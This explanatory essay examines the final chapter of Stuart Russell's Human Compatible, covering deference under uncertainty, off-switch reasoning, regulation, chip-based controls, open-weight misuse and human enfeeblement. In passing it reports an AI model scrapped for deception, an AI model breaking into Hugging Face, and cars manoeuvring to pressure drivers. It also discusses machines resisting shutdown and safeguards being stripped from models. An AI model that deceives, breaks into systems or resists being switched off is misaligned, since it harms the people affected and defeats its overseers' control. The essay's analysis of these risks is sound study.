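# "Problem Solved?": the last chapter of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible, on beneficial machines, governance, misuse and human enfeeblement

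## What does the chapter assume has been solved?

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, and a co-founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the earlier chapters he argues that the usual way of building AI will fail once machines become capable enough, and he proposes a replacement. In the tenth and last chapter, "Problem Solved?" (pages 246–256), he supposes that the replacement works and asks what people would still have to worry about.

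The chapter opens by imagining a golden age. If researchers succeed in building "provably beneficial" AI, meaning AI mathematically proven, under stated assumptions, to leave people better off, the risk of losing control over superintelligent machines disappears. Machines take over farm, factory and clerical work, and people look back on the early twenty-first century much as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes looked on life without government. A new paragraph then begins "Or perhaps not." Villains may get around the safeguards and release machines that nobody can control. People may also hand over so much of their knowledge and skill that they grow feeble, possibly against the machines' advice.

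These problems are left over only if the main one has been solved. On page 251, Russell invites the reader to "be optimistic and imagine" that mathematical analysis and useful products will have established his approach within a few years. He does not claim that the main problem was already solved in 2019.

### The standard model and its replacement

Russell calls the usual approach the "standard model", in which engineers build machinery that optimizes a fixed objective supplied from outside. He says on page 247 that this works only if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machinery.

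If a chess program plays badly, the programmer can stop it, change it and start again, and nobody is worse off. A household robot may have an incomplete objective and do harm that a reset cannot undo. Russell's running example, which he recalls on page 252, is a robot that roasts the family cat for dinner. Its order to feed the children leaves out the fact that they love the cat, and resetting the robot does not bring the cat back. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because the machine finds more ways to reach its objective, including ways its designers never thought to forbid. It also has a reason to resist being reset, since it cannot finish its task while switched off.

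In chapter 7 Russell replaces the fixed objective with three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. He calls these beneficial machines and expects them to defer to people by asking permission, acting cautiously when guidance is unclear and letting people switch them off (p. 247).

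### Why uncertainty produces deference

The mathematical form of the proposal is the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine has to work it out from what the person does.

A small calculation shows why the machine defers. Suppose it could book a hotel room for its owner, and the evidence so far gives a 0.6 probability that the booking is worth +10 to the owner and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

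| The machine's choice | Booking worth +10 (probability 0.6) | Booking worth −10 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the owner says yes in the good case and no in the bad one. The machine keeps the gain and avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is the difference between asking and acting. Russell's off-switch argument in chapter 8 works the same way. An owner who judges well will press the switch only when stopping is better for the owner, and since the machine's only objective is the owner's benefit, it has no reason to disable the switch.

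The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, but neither has to hold perfectly. Asking is still better if it reduces the payoff by less than 4. If the owner judges wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 10 × (0.6 − *e*), which stays above 2 until *e* reaches 0.4, the machine's own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead alone. In this example, the machine does better to defer as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is.

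The machine could stop deferring as it learns. Suppose the probability that the booking is good reaches 0.99. Acting is then worth 9.8 and asking 9.9. If asking has a downside greater than 0.1, or the owner errs more than once in a hundred times, the machine will act alone. That is fine if the machine really is right 99 times out of 100. But a machine that has become confident of something false has just as little reason to ask, and it can't tell from the arithmetic which situation it is in. The argument for deference therefore holds only if the machine is uncertain and its uncertainty is well founded.

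### The car at the four-way stop

Russell concedes on page 247 that the results so far belong to "a simplified and idealized setting". He believes "they will survive the transition to more realistic settings" and offers a self-driving car as evidence.

Cautious self-driving cars do badly at four-way stops when it is unclear who has the right of way. The car Russell describes reverses slightly, which shows the human driver that it is not about to go, so the human goes first. Russell stresses that no programmer put this maneuver in.

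Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modeled the human driver as someone who chooses nearly the best actions for his or her own reward function. They estimated that function by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. The car then planned its moves by computing how the person would respond to each. In Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, explained why the car backed up at an intersection. The model of human drivers came from highway driving, where people tend to speed up when they have more space around them, and backing up makes space.

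Ten licensed drivers tried the system in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Significantly more of them crossed first when the car planned for them to than when it only avoided collisions and maintained speed. Each trial had one human driver, and nobody tested the system on a road.

This is good evidence that a machine with a decent model of people can find sensible ways of dealing with them that its designers did not write down, but much weaker evidence that it will defer to them. The car gave way because the researchers had added a reward for letting the human go first in these trials, not because it was unsure what the driver wanted. It treated its estimate of the driver's preferences as settled while it planned. Russell calls this an assistance game, but in an assistance game the two players share one reward, and here each had its own. Dorsa Sadigh's later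 overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, more accurately describes the design as a leader–follower game. The same method also produced behavior that is useful in traffic but hardly deferential. One car merged in front of people to make them brake, and another blocked two lanes to push them into a third.

The paper Russell cites, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), comes somewhat closer. It adds a car that starts out unsure of the other driver's style or attentiveness and inches forward to find out. But the car is uncertain only about how the driver will behave, not about its own objective, and uncertainty about the objective is what is supposed to make a machine ask permission or accept being switched off.

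### Software, elections and companies

Russell also applies the idea to other things that ought to serve people, beginning with ordinary software. Programmers build software out of subroutines, small programs that each have an exact specification, like the square-root button on a calculator. A subroutine does not return control until it has met its specification, which Russell points out is the standard model on a small scale (p. 248). His example is a hard mathematical computation that may take weeks to reach the required precision. It might be better if the subroutine returned a rough answer after twenty seconds, reported how good it was, and asked whether to continue. Some of these questions would go all the way up to the human user, whose replies would refine the specifications at every level.

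Computer scientists have long written "anytime" algorithms, which can give a usable answer whenever somebody interrupts them. Russell adds the question to the user, so it matters a great deal how much the user is asked. Answering one question after twenty seconds is far better than waiting through weeks of computing. But a large program with thousands of subroutines that each needed guidance would be unusable unless most of the questions were answered at lower levels of the program.

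Russell argues on page 249 that governments fail in two ways. Those in power attend too much to their own preferences and learn too little about everyone else's. Elections are supposed to convey those preferences, but Russell estimates that they carry about one byte of information every few years. A byte is eight bits, or eight yes-or-no answers. This rough figure leaves out polls, petitions, lobbying, lawsuits and protests, through which governments also learn what people want. Still, it is hard to dispute that ballots carry little information. A voter who chooses between two candidates provides a single bit, which has to represent that voter's views on taxes, schools, war and everything else.

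Companies have much better information, from market research and from what customers buy. But they also shape what customers want, through advertising, cultural influence and, as Russell notes, even chemical addiction. This is a problem for the third principle. If a machine learns about preferences from behavior and can also change that behavior, making customers easier to satisfy may be easier than satisfying them as they are. At the end of chapter 9, Russell discusses how preferences change and which ways of changing them are acceptable. He leaves the question open and calls for "extreme caution" about changing them deliberately. When he describes the golden age on page 246, he assumes that this question has been settled too.

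### Where the assumption stands in 2026

Seven years after the book, the optimistic supposition on page 251 has not come true. The dominant way of turning language models into assistants has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, engineers fit a reward function to their judgments, and further training pushes the model toward answers that score well. As in Russell's third principle, the information comes from human choices, but the model then pursues the fitted score as its objective, and nothing in the procedure encourages it to stay uncertain about what the user wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes two consequences. Training can reward deception because human judges can be fooled. It also discourages clarifying questions because the judges rate single replies.

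Their alternative is a much larger assistance game, with more than 10^400 possible goals where earlier ones had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Every correct block earns the pair a point, and every wrong one loses them a point. A standard trial-and-error learning method failed because most early guesses were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

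In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A separate search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the person's own building actions from 245 to 179. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, which built about 3 percent of the house, the person took 241 building actions. Human participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The AssistanceZero assistant also responded well to correction. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

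This supports Russell's belief better than the car does, because here the machine is uncertain about the goal it serves. The setting is still easy, though. The player sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house on screen, so the preferences are exact and the player knows them perfectly. They do not change, and nobody else's preferences conflict with them. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a similar way to train language models, treating each chat message as a move in the game, but leave it for future work.

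Russell's recent remarks may sound like a retreat. The Information published an interview with him, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, in October 2026, the week after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that he had first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He called that goal unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

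None of this contradicts the book. A machine aligned once and for all is a standard-model machine with a better objective. It is safe only if that objective is complete and correct, which Russell thinks nobody can guarantee. His proposal requires the machine to allow that it may be wrong about what people want, rather than to know what they want. In the hotel example, a machine that is certain the booking is good gains nothing by asking.

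## Can law and policing keep AI safe?

A sound design protects people only if developers use it. On pages 249–253 Russell asks who could make them do so. He begins with nuclear technology, where the answer was fairly simple because the United States "held all the nuclear cards" after the Second World War. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international regulator to the United Nations in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Russell calls the sole global overseer of nuclear energy, started work in 1957. Control of AI, by contrast, is spread among many parties, Russell writes.

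### Many hands

The United States, China and the European Union fund a lot of AI research, but almost all of it takes place outside secure national laboratories. University researchers form an international community with its own conferences and professional societies. Companies probably make most of the investment. Russell lists the leading companies in 2019 as Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in the United States, and Baidu, Tencent and, less prominently, Alibaba in China. The list omits OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

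Russell simplifies the nuclear history. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the United States had lost its monopoly before Eisenhower spoke. The agency could still do its job because nuclear programs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Software is different because anyone can easily copy it and send it anywhere. Russell leaves this difference out of his comparison, though it matters at least as much as the number of players. His later proposals for computer chips are an attempt to deal with it.

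Russell thinks the players can cooperate because they all want to keep control of their systems. They agree less on other goals. Companies that profit from rapid deployment, for example, may not share governments' wish to avoid mass unemployment. To turn the shared interest in control into action, Russell looks to organizations with "convening power", whose invitations people accept. The UN can bring together governments and researchers, and the World Economic Forum can do the same for governments and corporations. The Forum had already counted nearly three hundred efforts to write ethical principles for AI, which Russell finds more funny than reassuring.

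The common interest has turned out to be real, but too weak to end the race between AI companies. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell believes the head of every main AI company wants to "disarm". None can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would fire its chief. A convener can bring the heads together, but it cannot punish anyone who later breaks the agreement.

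### Templates and proofs

Russell saw progress in 2019, "at least around the edges" (p. 251). Governments were appointing advisory bodies and working on rules for privacy, racial bias and self-driving cars. Two rules had some bearing on control. European data protection law partly required explanations for automated decisions, and a new Californian law forbade AI systems to impersonate humans in certain circumstances. But he says nobody had a recommendation on control itself that a government could carry out. A law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have had no effect, because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for achieving either.

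His own scheme therefore begins with research and reaches regulation later (pp. 251–252):

1. Researchers establish the provably beneficial approach through mathematical analysis and through useful products.
2. They define safety and controllability precisely.
3. Regulators, or somebody else (Russell does not say who), issue design templates for various kinds of software. A program must match a template before anyone can sell it or connect it to the internet.
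4. Software companies may add templates of their own if they supply proofs that these meet the requirements.
5. People report faults, and developers update systems that behave badly.
6. Professional bodies write codes of conduct around provably safe programs, and universities teach the theorems and methods.

With a template, somebody has to prove the hard theorem only once. Each later developer then just has to show that a program fits the template, much as app developers have to pass Apple's tests before they can sell in its store. Unlike those tests, a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow.

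Russell also compares software with medicines. Drug companies must show through clinical trials that a product is safe and works, whereas the rules for software companies amount to "the empty set". The comparison supports requiring checks before sale, but not proofs, because clinical trials yield statistical evidence about a sample of patients, and regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Russell is therefore asking more of software than governments ask of medicine. He can defend that on the grounds that an AI system, unlike a drug, might resist being recalled.

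### What would be proved?

Producing the proofs, which looked like the hardest part of the scheme in 2019, has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

The method started from fuzzing tests, which feed a program arbitrary inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a general statement that no input can make the program crash, and Claude proved the statement. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes and rule out memory errors in code for the RISC-V family of processors. They are about 180 million lines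 long. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed.

This is a real advance for the fourth step, but it does little for the second. "Leaves people better off" has no exact definition, unlike "no memory errors", and a library can be free of memory errors while it serves a program that cheats its users. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write from inside a verification company, argue more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck.

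Suppose a template lets a shopping assistant buy something without asking only when it estimates at least a 95 percent chance that its owner would approve. A proof could establish that the program never breaks this rule. If the assistant's estimates are sound, the owner will object to at most 10 of every 200 such purchases on average. If the owner would approve only 70 percent of them, 60 will be unwanted, and the proof will still be valid. A stronger theorem would need an assumption about how accurately the machine judges what people want, and that assumption concerns the owner as much as the software.

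Russell imagined digital assistants that people could trust with their credit cards, email and finances because the assistants "know when it's OK to go ahead" (p. 251). Assistants of this kind are already on sale, and people are evidently willing to give them their credit cards before anyone has supplied the mathematics. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases.

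### The rules that came

Russell predicted that the industry would have to accept rules on how its products affect people, including bans on designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior" (p. 252). He was partly right. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban is narrower than he predicted, because a product that people merely find hard to stop using remains legal.

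The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, come closer to Russell's checks before sale, including a requirement that a human overseer be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A stop button solves only part of Russell's problem, because he worried about a machine with a reason to keep people from pressing it.

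The G7 countries had proposed an international panel on AI, which Russell hoped might come to resemble the UN's climate panel. It became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and later joined forces with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel of 40 members in 2025. Both panels assess evidence but have no power to stop a product. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain could lead on global guardrails when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but only if the United States and China take part.

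American policy in 2026 combined voluntary promises with sudden orders. In June the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In September companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

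Audits can still be useful without a definition of safe AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy AI in ways that outsiders can verify. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. California took a similar approach in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way the state implements the law to affect AI governance well beyond California. Unlike Russell's templates, which concern the machine itself, these rules concern a company's conduct, and a careful company can still build a machine that it does not understand.

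Nobody has yet precisely defined "safe" AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a US Senate forum that "safe" was still "too general and ill-defined a requirement". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American proposal to treat AI like nuclear material, likewise complains that AI has no equivalent of the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each of which has fixed safeguards. It would give federal agencies six months to create such categories for AI.

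### Proof before release

For the meantime, Russell proposes a set of "red lines". In the Senate statement he asked that developers prove, before release, that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Any system that crossed a line would have to be withdrawn from the market. He conceded that a system could meet these requirements and still do harm. The requirements are more practical than the book's demand, because copying is far easier to define than benefit. Defamation is harder to define than copying, since whether a statement defames someone depends on facts outside the machine.

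He repeated the demand in September 2026, in reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had proposed slowing AI development without stopping it, as a safety car slows a Formula 1 race. According to InternetUA, Russell objected that safety requirements cannot depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft, he argued, flies when it has passed its tests and has a certificate, even if that takes more than a year. He wants the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems to be about one in 100 million per year, and says that some company heads put it between one in ten and one in five.

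Testing alone could never establish a figure that low. If a system runs for *n* years without a failure, by standard statistics we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Getting below one in 100 million would take 300 million years without a failure. Aircraft engineers reach very small figures by combining the known failure rates of parts they understand, but nobody understands the inside of a large neural network in that way. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a January webinar, reports that Russell compared AI companies to an airline industry that breeds giant birds and cannot promise that the birds won't eat the passengers. He also suggested that training giant black boxes may not be a workable way to build AI at all.

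At the webinar he also cited Boeing's 737 Max, two of which crashed and killed 346 people, as an example of what happens when a company bypasses certification. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had withheld information about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. The case supports certification only where the examiner is independent and can see everything, which is a demanding condition for auditors hired by AI companies.

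Russell's description of Silicon Valley as strenuously opposed to "regulation of any kind" no longer fits. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it was time for binding rules modelled on the FAA's. Russell also hoped that it would not take "a Chernobyl-sized disaster" to overcome the industry's resistance, but he told NDTV in February 2026 that one company head considered such a disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, gives the rest of the reasoning, which is that without such a disaster governments would stay out until something bigger and perhaps irreversible happened.

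President Trump, whom InternetUA quotes alongside Russell, calls the talk of human extinction "fake" and says legal limits would weaken the United States and help China. Russell replied at the webinar that China has perhaps the strictest AI regulation in the world. That answers the claim that any regulation makes a country fall behind, but not the worry about his own rule, which would stop American companies until they could prove something nobody can yet prove. Chinese law requires no such proof, so only an agreement that includes China would address that worry.

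Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), Bogdanov, who directs an information security institute at the Estonian firm Cybernetica, calls stories of machines breaking into servers on their own a smokescreen for more ordinary cyber and economic risks. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the warnings seriously but cautions against using them as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. A scheme like Russell's carries that danger, because a large company can afford proofs and licences more easily than a small one. That is a reason not to let the companies write the requirements. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate in which he and the physicist Max Tegmark agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work, though Tegmark is far more worried about AI.

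Some people think Russell asks for too little. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects talk of safety proofs because such talk implies a small risk that more care could remove. It compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would discuss the seatbelts. The two positions are close in practice for now, because Russell's rule also forbids the launch if nobody can supply the proof.

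### Villains who lose control

Russell next considers "Dr. Evil", his name for the criminals, terrorists and rogue states that would get around any limits on design (p. 253). He fears that they would lose control of badly designed machines to which they had given evil objectives and access to weapons, and this worries him more than the chance that their schemes would succeed.

This follows from Russell's account of the standard model. Somebody who builds a very capable machine with a fixed objective cannot reliably control it, and a malicious objective makes the outcome worse. Control can also fail without malicious intent. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Etzioni and Tegmark disagreed about whether to blame the model or human error, but under either explanation the break-in could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting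 it.

Russell argues that regulation is worth having even if villains ignore it, just as laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. The rules would still have to be policed, and in 2019 the police were already failing to control ordinary cybercrime, which by one estimate he cites had over two billion victims and cost around $600 billion a year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have proposed using beneficial superintelligent machines to find and destroy malicious ones. Russell would use such tools, with as little damage to personal freedom as possible, but he takes no comfort in people huddling in bunkers while superintelligences fight, "even if some of them are on our side". He would rather stop malicious AI before it runs. As a first step, he proposes an international campaign against cybercrime and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty under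 which countries outlaw the same computer crimes and help each other investigate them. The campaign would provide an organizational model for preventing uncontrolled AI and spread the understanding that creating an uncontrolled AI program is suicidal in the long run, like creating a pandemic organism (p. 254).

The convention grew from 64 countries at the end of 2019 to about 80 by 2025, but Russia and China stayed out. In December 2019, two months after the book appeared, the UN General Assembly voted for a Russian proposal to draft a separate treaty. It adopted the text in 2024, and about seventy countries signed in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that the new treaty would help governments spy on their critics. The world now has two partly rival treaties instead of one coordinated campaign. Both mainly help police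 gather evidence after a crime, which is of limited use against a program that nobody can switch off.

### Open weights and locked chips

By November 2026, Russell was warning that people could successfully misuse open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarizes his interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR. He said that within a year these models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users can remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons.

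The two fears are about different machines. A superintelligent machine with a fixed objective is a danger to its own user, but a less capable model that does roughly what its user asks is a danger to everybody else, because a criminal's plan won't fail through loss of control. Solving the control problem could make misuse worse. If Russell's design worked and its details were public, a criminal could keep the machine obedient but change whose preferences it serves. Russell told ERR that a machine that lacks information should put humanity's interests above those of its individual user. That would help only as long as the user could not retrain it.

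Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, wants public money for open-source models because companies now make the trade-offs between safety and capability in secret. Publishing a model lets outsiders study its biases, but the developer can no longer recall it. Since the danger Russell describes grows with capability, the case for openness is strongest for weaker models.

Russell has proposed two technical remedies, the first of which is a shutdown code. In 2023 he told the senators that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. He now adds, according to Daily Baltic, that the code must be cryptographic, so that a dangerous model could not decipher it, disable it or remove it by copying itself. But the model's owner could also avoid the code, because a downloaded model is a file of numbers that can be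 run with other software that omits it.

The second remedy, a lock built into the chip, therefore matters more. Software costs nothing to copy, but making chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers, as Russell pointed out at the January webinar. Chips could therefore be a point of control, as uranium is for nuclear inspectors. As he describes it, a program would come with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, and the chip would check the proof and refuse to run any program that failed. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and no central authority would have to approve each program.

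Somebody would still have to decide what the proof must show, and whoever did so would have a say over every program the new chips ran. The chips already in use have no such lock and will keep working for years. Every major chipmaking country, including China, would also have to take part, because villains would buy chips from any that did not.

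## Why might people lose their abilities to machines that work well?

Russell's last problem needs neither a villain nor a faulty machine. On pages 254–255 he argues that if machines serve people well enough, people may stop learning to do things for themselves, until they can no longer run their own civilization. Enfeeblement is the name for this gradual loss of knowledge, skill and self-direction. The argument has four steps:

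1. A civilization lasts only if each new generation learns it again. Paper can carry knowledge, but it does nothing until the knowledge reaches somebody's mind.
2. Machines change this because they can act on knowledge as well as store it. Eventually they could run civilization without people.
3. People would then have no practical reason to spend years learning, or to make their children do so.
4. Once that reason has gone, the process is very hard to reverse.

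Russell thinks well-designed machines would see the danger and object, but that "myopic, lazy humans" might overrule them.

Russell says that humanity would in a real sense lose a trillion years of learning. He puts the number of people who have lived on Earth at more than 100 billion, so the total works out to about ten years of learning and teaching per person. He doesn't state this average, but it is plausible for a history in which many people died as children.

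The figure counts total effort, most of which went into teaching each generation the same things again, so it makes recovery look harder than it would be. If all eight billion people alive today had to start from nothing, ten years of study each would come to 80 billion person-years, or 8 percent of the trillion. The machines would still have the knowledge and could teach it. The hard part would be getting anybody to begin, because parents who had never studied would have to push their children through years of work that neither saw any need for.

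### Forster's Machine and WALL-E's autopilot

Russell illustrates the danger with a short story and a film. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes people who live underground, each alone in a room, while a Machine meets all their needs. Vashti is content with this life, but her son Kuno warns her that the Machine is failing. No engineer understands more than part of it. As Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) recounts, people come to worship the Machine as a god, and Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. The repairs never come, and people get used to the faults. When the Machine stops, the underground civilization dies, and only people on the surface remain to rebuild.

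In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), people left a garbage-covered Earth centuries ago, and their descendants live on a spaceship where robots do all the work and do it well. The passengers ride around in floating chairs, stare at screens and can barely walk. When a robot brings back a living plant, a sign that Earth can support life again, the captain wants to go home. But the autopilot is a standard-model machine with a fixed objective, an old order never to return. It keeps following the order after the reason for it has gone, and it fights the captain until he manages to switch it off.

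Neither story quite fits Russell's case, in which the machines keep working and obey. Forster's people die because nobody can repair a decaying system, but superintelligent machines could presumably repair themselves. The comfortable, idle passengers of *WALL-E* are a closer match, except that a disobedient autopilot keeps them in space. Russell writes that the cruise "goes on forever—exactly as envisaged" in the film, but the film's cruise ends when the captain gets curious, asks the ship's computer about Earth and farming, and takes everybody home. The film is only a cartoon, but it points to the weakness of the fourth step, because the computer had kept the knowledge and one curious person was enough to start using it again.

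Russell thinks human helplessness would be bad in itself, even if the machines never broke down or disobeyed. In a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called a human race without purpose, knowledge or autonomy a disaster, and listed it alongside nuclear war and climate change. He also said that, in the long run, people do not want to become feeble, so a machine that served their preferences would take this into account.

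Enfeeblement could also undo the deference that was supposed to keep people in control, a problem Russell does not mention. As in the hotel example, asking is worthwhile only if the owner judges well enough. People who understand less about medicine or law will more often choose something that doesn't get them what they want, and at some point a machine built exactly as Russell proposes would stop asking them.

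### Why nobody would bother to learn

Russell calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off. Any one person may see no point in spending years learning skills that machines already have, but if everybody thinks this way, humanity loses its autonomy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. In a community of 1,000 people, each person who learns gives up 10 units of value and gets 3 back. Each person's learning also gives 0.01 units to every member, including the learner.

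| One person's choice | If the other 999 learn | If nobody else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 3 | −6.99 |
| Don't learn | 9.99 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a person is 6.99 better off not learning. So nobody learns and everyone gets 0, although each would gain 3 if all of them learned. Suppose that before the machines came, learning returned 12 to the learner, mostly in wages. Everyone would have learned for selfish reasons, and the community would have benefited without anybody having to think about it. Once the machines take away the wages, people stop learning and the community loses that benefit too.

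The tragedy depends entirely on the 0.01. If learning does nothing for other people, the learner loses 10 and gains 3, and everyone is right to skip it. This is true of plenty of skills, such as sharpening a quill. Russell's argument requires skills whose loss harms others, but he does not list any. Medical knowledge is an obvious candidate today, but it would no longer save other people's lives if machines were better doctors. The skills that would still benefit everyone are mostly judging what the machines are doing, bringing up children who can judge it too, and arguing sensibly about what to ask for. This seems to be what Russell means by the autonomy of the human race.

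Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a formal model with a similar structure in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know, but is rewarded only for learning about the patient. An AI that gives good advice about each patient removes much of the reason to make that effort, so doctors add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile, old knowledge goes out of date because the world keeps changing.

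The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 4, it reduces effort by 34 percent. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge can lose all of it, and once the AI's advice is accurate enough, every society does. Below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, though more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, better AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it.

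An elasticity of 4 is a very strong reaction. Most estimates of how people's working hours respond to pay are well below 1, though learning may be different. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the number the whole result depends on, and that curiosity and professional standards may keep people learning anyway. The best evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers may have stopped working problems out together, or they may be doing it where researchers can't see them.

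Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, complains that each generation in the model has identical people making one choice, with no older generation living alongside them. Real grandparents teach children without expecting much in return. Their teaching could slow the decline a good deal, but it would not stop it for long if they had learned little themselves.

The basic version of the model also differs from Russell's scenario, in which machines retain all the knowledge that people have forgotten. In the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, so its advice becomes useless once people have forgotten how to interpret it. Acemoglu and colleagues also try a version closer to what Russell fears, in which AI produces knowledge of its own, as it can in areas such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but people still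 put in less effort as the advice improves.

### Doctors and programmers

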